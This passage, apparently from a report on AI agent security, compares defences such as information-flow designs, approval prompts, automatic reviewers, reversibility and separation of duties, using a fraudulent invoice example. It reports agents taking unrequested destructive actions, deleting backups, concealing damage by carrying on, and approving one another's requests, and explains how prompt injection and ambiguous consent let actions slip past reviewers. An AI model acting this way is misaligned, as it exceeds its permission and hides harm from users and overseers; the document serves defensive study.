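An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Whether this is safe depends on what information the agent had at the start.

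*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses formal proofs to examine when an agent should lose a tool. It compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two possible values of the user's private data apart by watching the agent, an attacker could also tell them apart by watching the reference agent.

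This definition permits disclosures the user intended. Suppose Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through a planted instruction learns only what an honest request would have revealed. If the attacker also obtains a password reset code this way, the agent fails the test, because the reference agent would never send one.

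Dongol then considers an agent that reads a stranger's email, reads a secret, and at some point loses its ability to send messages:

| When the agent loses the sending tool | What can leak |
|---|---|
| After reading the secret | The secret, and anything already in memory |
| After reading the email but before the secret | Anything already in memory |
| Before reading the email | Nothing through that tool |

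Meta's example resembles the middle row. It is safe if the agent starts with no private data, but not if the agent remembers any from an earlier job.

Dongol proved that any fixed plan is relatively secure if, before the agent reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call. However, an agent that has lost its email tool can't answer the email it has just read. Dongol also notes that a system that blocks every call would pass his test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. His proofs cover leaks, but not attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so they don't apply to the timber payment.

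### Duplicates, wrong labels and plans that depend on reading

None of these designs would detect that the second payment to the cleaners is a mistake. Both copies of the invoice came from the real cleaning company, so their labels are correct. In CaMeL, the program would reach the second copy, look up the right account number and pay again. The privileged model could write the program to compare each bill with earlier payments, but it would have to include that check before seeing the mailbox.

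Labels can also fail to catch a misread request. The agent in Anthropic's log was interpreting a trusted user when it guessed at the meaning of "cancel my job". A program that cancels the wrong job would count as trusted because the request was. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misinterpret users even when all the data is trustworthy. If the plan is written as code, a person or another program can at least inspect it before it runs.

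The labels may be wrong too. Mail servers can often verify which address an email came from, but somebody who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can send a false bill from the real address. The firm's own records are only as reliable as the way people update them. If a clerk copied the fraudster's account number from the timber email into the supplier list last month, CaMeL would treat it as trusted and pay it without asking anyone.

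Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tools have clear meanings. They therefore suit browser agents as poorly as the permission rules in the last section.

The designs fit worst when the agent must read something before it knows what to do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue in GitLab. It opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both. Text on a web page has changed the agent's task, as a prompt injection does, but here the user would probably welcome the change. Coding agents often work this way, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

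FIDES offers a partial solution, in which the main model can write a list of possible tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and the quarantined model can choose from the list after reading the message. An attacker may be able to influence that choice, so the user must be able to tolerate any task on the list being done at the wrong time. If the office manager asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email requests, a short list will leave out some of the work. A longer list could cover it, but would give more options to anyone who breaks into the accountant's mailbox.

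## Checking and undoing actions: approval, automatic review and reversibility

The second payment to the cleaners stays under the cap, goes to an approved payee and depends only on genuine data. The office manager could still catch it by checking it before the money leaves the bank, or get the money back afterwards. Accounts departments have long done both, but an agent takes too many steps for a person to check each one as carefully.

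### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Most agents can ask the user for approval before they act. The harness pauses at a tool call and shows it to the user, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow every later call of the same kind. This works well if the user reads and understands each request.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle approval requests from agents. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeat the purpose of an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so practitioners are probably less careful than they reported.

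Each harmless request for approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical checks, one that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers five hundred. A dangerous action deep in the longer queue is more likely to get through, even though the second check refers far more actions for review.

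Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rate is weak evidence that users approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a job. Some presumably wanted a different approach and hadn't noticed any danger, but they must at least have read the plan. A quarter of interactive sessions now begin with the permission prompts switched off.

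*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so even an alert reader may miss a problem. If the invoice assistant asks whether to pay the timber supplier $4,200, the manager will say yes, because she pays a similar bill every month. A note that the account number has changed since last month would give her a reason to stop.

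### One dangerous command per session

The August 2026 Anthropic post that included the Trajectory Labs results also described an experiment comparing people with the company's automatic reviewer, a second model that judges the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

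The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 6 more than the reviewer alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, but fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop. The reviewer's blocking rate did not change with session length.

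Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was at stake would surely look harder than someone paid to work on a stranger's code. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and even the testers who weren't yet tired caught only about one command in six. The exact figure of 13.6% may not apply to anyone else, but the gap is too large for the artificial setting to explain all of it.

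Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. These figures rely on a model's grading of harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

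### A study in which people did better

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. One of the seven was a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them approved. Without that action, they blocked about 68%.

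Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so a lack of stakes can't fully explain the poor results in Anthropic's experiment. The difference in prompts probably mattered more. Yan's prompts were in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount. People saw only 18 of them, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't requested, so they had little time to tire and were often reminded to be suspicious. With a coding agent, the usual situation is closer to one bad command in a long run of routine ones.

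A second group of users had help from a model, which approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all seven unrequested actions, but users still approved 46% of those seven. This kind of check still depends on the user's judgment, because it refers doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them.

The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Yan randomly assigned most participants but later recruited some for this group alone. The study can't show why the group approved so many actions, but it does show that letting people write their own rules has limited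 value if most of those rules postpone the decision.

### What the automatic reviewer sees

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes tool results so that text planted in an email can't reach the reviewer directly. When Anthropic put the explanations and tool results back, the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

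However, the reviewer can't determine where the agent got a value, so, like AgentVisor's reviewer, it would have little basis for stopping the timber payment.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data to outsiders or disabling logs. An organisation can change these rules and list the systems it trusts. If an action matches a rule, the reviewer checks for an exception and then looks for authorisation in the user's own words. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, so the agent can't take it as an instruction. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the reviewer should block even if the user asks for them.

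When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. Most blocked actions therefore never reach a tired person, unlike those in Yan's second group.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. In its illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so the user would have answered 3 questions instead of 720.

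### How much the reviewers miss

The false-positive rate of such a check is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The false-negative rate was 17% (about nine misses) on 52 real overeager actions, most of which presumably came from the same kind of work as Anthropic's incident log. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

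The reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block if in doubt. It missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flagged. This removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most of the reviewer's blocks may be mistakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

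In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated loosely related consent as permission. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the reviewer took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission for the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

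Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the same reviewer and got far worse results. They wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 81.0% of the dangerous ones went through. The reviewer assessed only 160 of the 253 actions, and among those it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

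The two tests covered very different actions. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 actions, during the session or afterwards, so they were probably fairly conspicuous. Ji and colleagues chose requests that were ambiguous about consent, which is where the reviewer does worst. They attribute their different result to the workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's. Only some of the requests people make are vague, so 81% is too pessimistic for ordinary work, and 17% is too optimistic for vague instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned at launch that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

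Ji and colleagues tested an early version of the reviewer, since they published their results on 4 April. Since then, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic has given it more information about the systems it protects. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This drop doesn't measure how much better the reviewer has become at judging vague requests, so repeating the April test would be more useful here than running another set of attacks.

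Results for both companies' reviewers vary with the kind of action:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April (OpenAI's reviewer) | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions taken on ambiguous requests | 81.0% |

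Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands in the August experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would prefer to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating their reviewer as a guarantee of security.

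As with the invoice assistant's payment errors, the risk of at least one miss grows with each attempt. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the company's own experiment, this will probably help only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the tests it had published covered only the coding agent.

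### Actions that can be undone

If an action is easy to reverse, it matters much less whether anyone judged it correctly beforehand. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action $a$ as reversible if there is a second action, $a^{-1}$, that puts everything back as it was:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Here $\text{exec}$ means carrying out the action, and $\text{id}$ means no change. Renaming a file is reversible in this sense, but paying a bill isn't, because the assistant can't take the money back and the firm can only ask for a refund.

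A refund is a compensating action, which makes up for a step without truly reversing it. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare compensating actions in advance and run them in reverse order if a job fails. For example, an AI agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel might cancel the hotel first, then the flight. Such systems are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found some way of rolling back changes in only 27. Fewer still could undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion.

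*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss and only 31% involved damage that was easy to repair. People are more likely to write about disasters, so ordinary mistakes are probably easier to fix. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% had the agent carrying on as if nothing had happened, so users can't count on an agent to report damage in time to undo it.

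### Delays, backups and staging copies

Whether an action can be undone often depends on the system around it. With delayed deletion, a storage service hides the files an agent deletes and erases them only after a set period, such as 30 days, so nobody has to decide at the time whether a deletion is right. The files take up storage during that period, and the method doesn't suit data that the firm must erase immediately. It also fails if the agent has permission to erase the hidden files permanently.

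The same applies to backups, which the agent at PocketOS deleted along with the database. The agent's credentials should not give it access to the backups, and somebody should occasionally try restoring from them to check that they work.

Staging lets an agent work on a copy instead of the original. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the change looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it before it became final. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

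The user still has to give approval at the end, but for one set of actual changes instead of a long series of commands. A set of changes is more like the plans that Claude Code users often reject, so people may read it more carefully. This kind of safeguard doesn't help once information has left the system, so the buyer who came for Robb's keyboard will still know his address, whatever Robb restores.

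Spending limits don't undo a payment, but they do buy time. If the bank allows the assistant to spend at most $C$ a week, and somebody checks the statement every $n$ weeks, then the most the firm can lose between checks is

$$L = nC$$

With a weekly limit of $15,000, the firm could lose $60,000 if the manager checks every four weeks, but only $15,000 if she checks every week. The bank could also hold each payment for a day before sending it, but this helps only if someone looks at the list during that day.

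### One party prepares, another releases

A firm might require a second signature on a clerk's large payments. This is an example of separation of duties, the rule that nobody should both prepare and approve a sensitive action. Likewise, the invoice assistant could prepare the month's payments, and the manager could release them from her own login.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a four-part system for agents that run commands on a computer. The first component proposes an action, the second applies fixed rules to it, the third carries out only what the second has approved, and the fourth later checks the records. Each approval works once and only for the exact content that the second component examined, so an agent can't get approval for one action and then take another.

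With no controls, 98.3% of 117 attempts to get round the rules succeeded. Separating the roles reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. However, the system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). All six refusals happened because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the rules did, so matching the two more closely might avoid some of them.

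Jing's 7.7% figure depends on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing reran 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted, so the close agreement is partly luck. All the tests ran on one computer. Jing also counted every request for approval as if it had been granted, which makes the results a cautious estimate for an agent that runs unattended. By the same count, three models given only a written instruction to ask for approval before acting allowed 78.1% of dangerous operations, though this method counts an operation as allowed even if the model did ask.

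The second party could be another agent, but Jing cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by passing them through one another. Two agents that both read the timber email may also make the same mistake, as two human signers might. A checker that sees only the firm's supplier records has a better chance of catching the fraud, because the fraudster's email can't change those records.

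People who release payments also need protection against fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the work. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as the medical centre did with its fake phishing emails. A firm with 40 payments a month could include one fake bill and see whether the manager releases it. The bank would need to block that payment if she did.

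### What catches the duplicate invoice

The cleaning company sent the same bill twice, so both copies have the same number. Ordinary code between the assistant and the bank can check for this:

```
key = (supplier, invoice_number)
if key in started_payments: hold for the manager
else: record key, then pay
```

The code records the payment before making it. If the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant may assume the payment failed and try again, but the second attempt will find the key and wait for the manager. A crash after the payment is recorded but before it is made can leave a genuine bill unpaid, though a late payment is usually easier to put right than a double one.

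Single-use approvals would have a similar effect if the firm tied each one to an invoice number. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Once each approval expired after use, the system blocked every attempt.

If the cleaners had reissued the bill under a new number, neither measure would notice. The firm could also limit how much each supplier may receive in a month. The cleaners charge $600, so a limit of $650 leaves room for small changes but not for a second payment. These rules treat the invoice example as follows:

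| Rule | Timber payment to the fraudster | Same cleaning bill twice | Cleaning bill reissued under a new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment per invoice number | Goes through | Held | Goes through |
| Monthly limit for each supplier | Goes through if the amount is normal | Held | Held |
| Manager compares account numbers before release | Held | Goes through | Goes through |
| Manager compares recent payments before release | Goes through | Held | Held |

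The last two rows assume that the manager does the comparison properly every time. Software could do most of it and show her only the differences, which would leave her with a few cases to decide. Some held payments will be genuine. In a month when the cleaners come twice, the supplier limit will hold money the firm owes them, and the manager will have to remember the extra visit or ask someone who was there.
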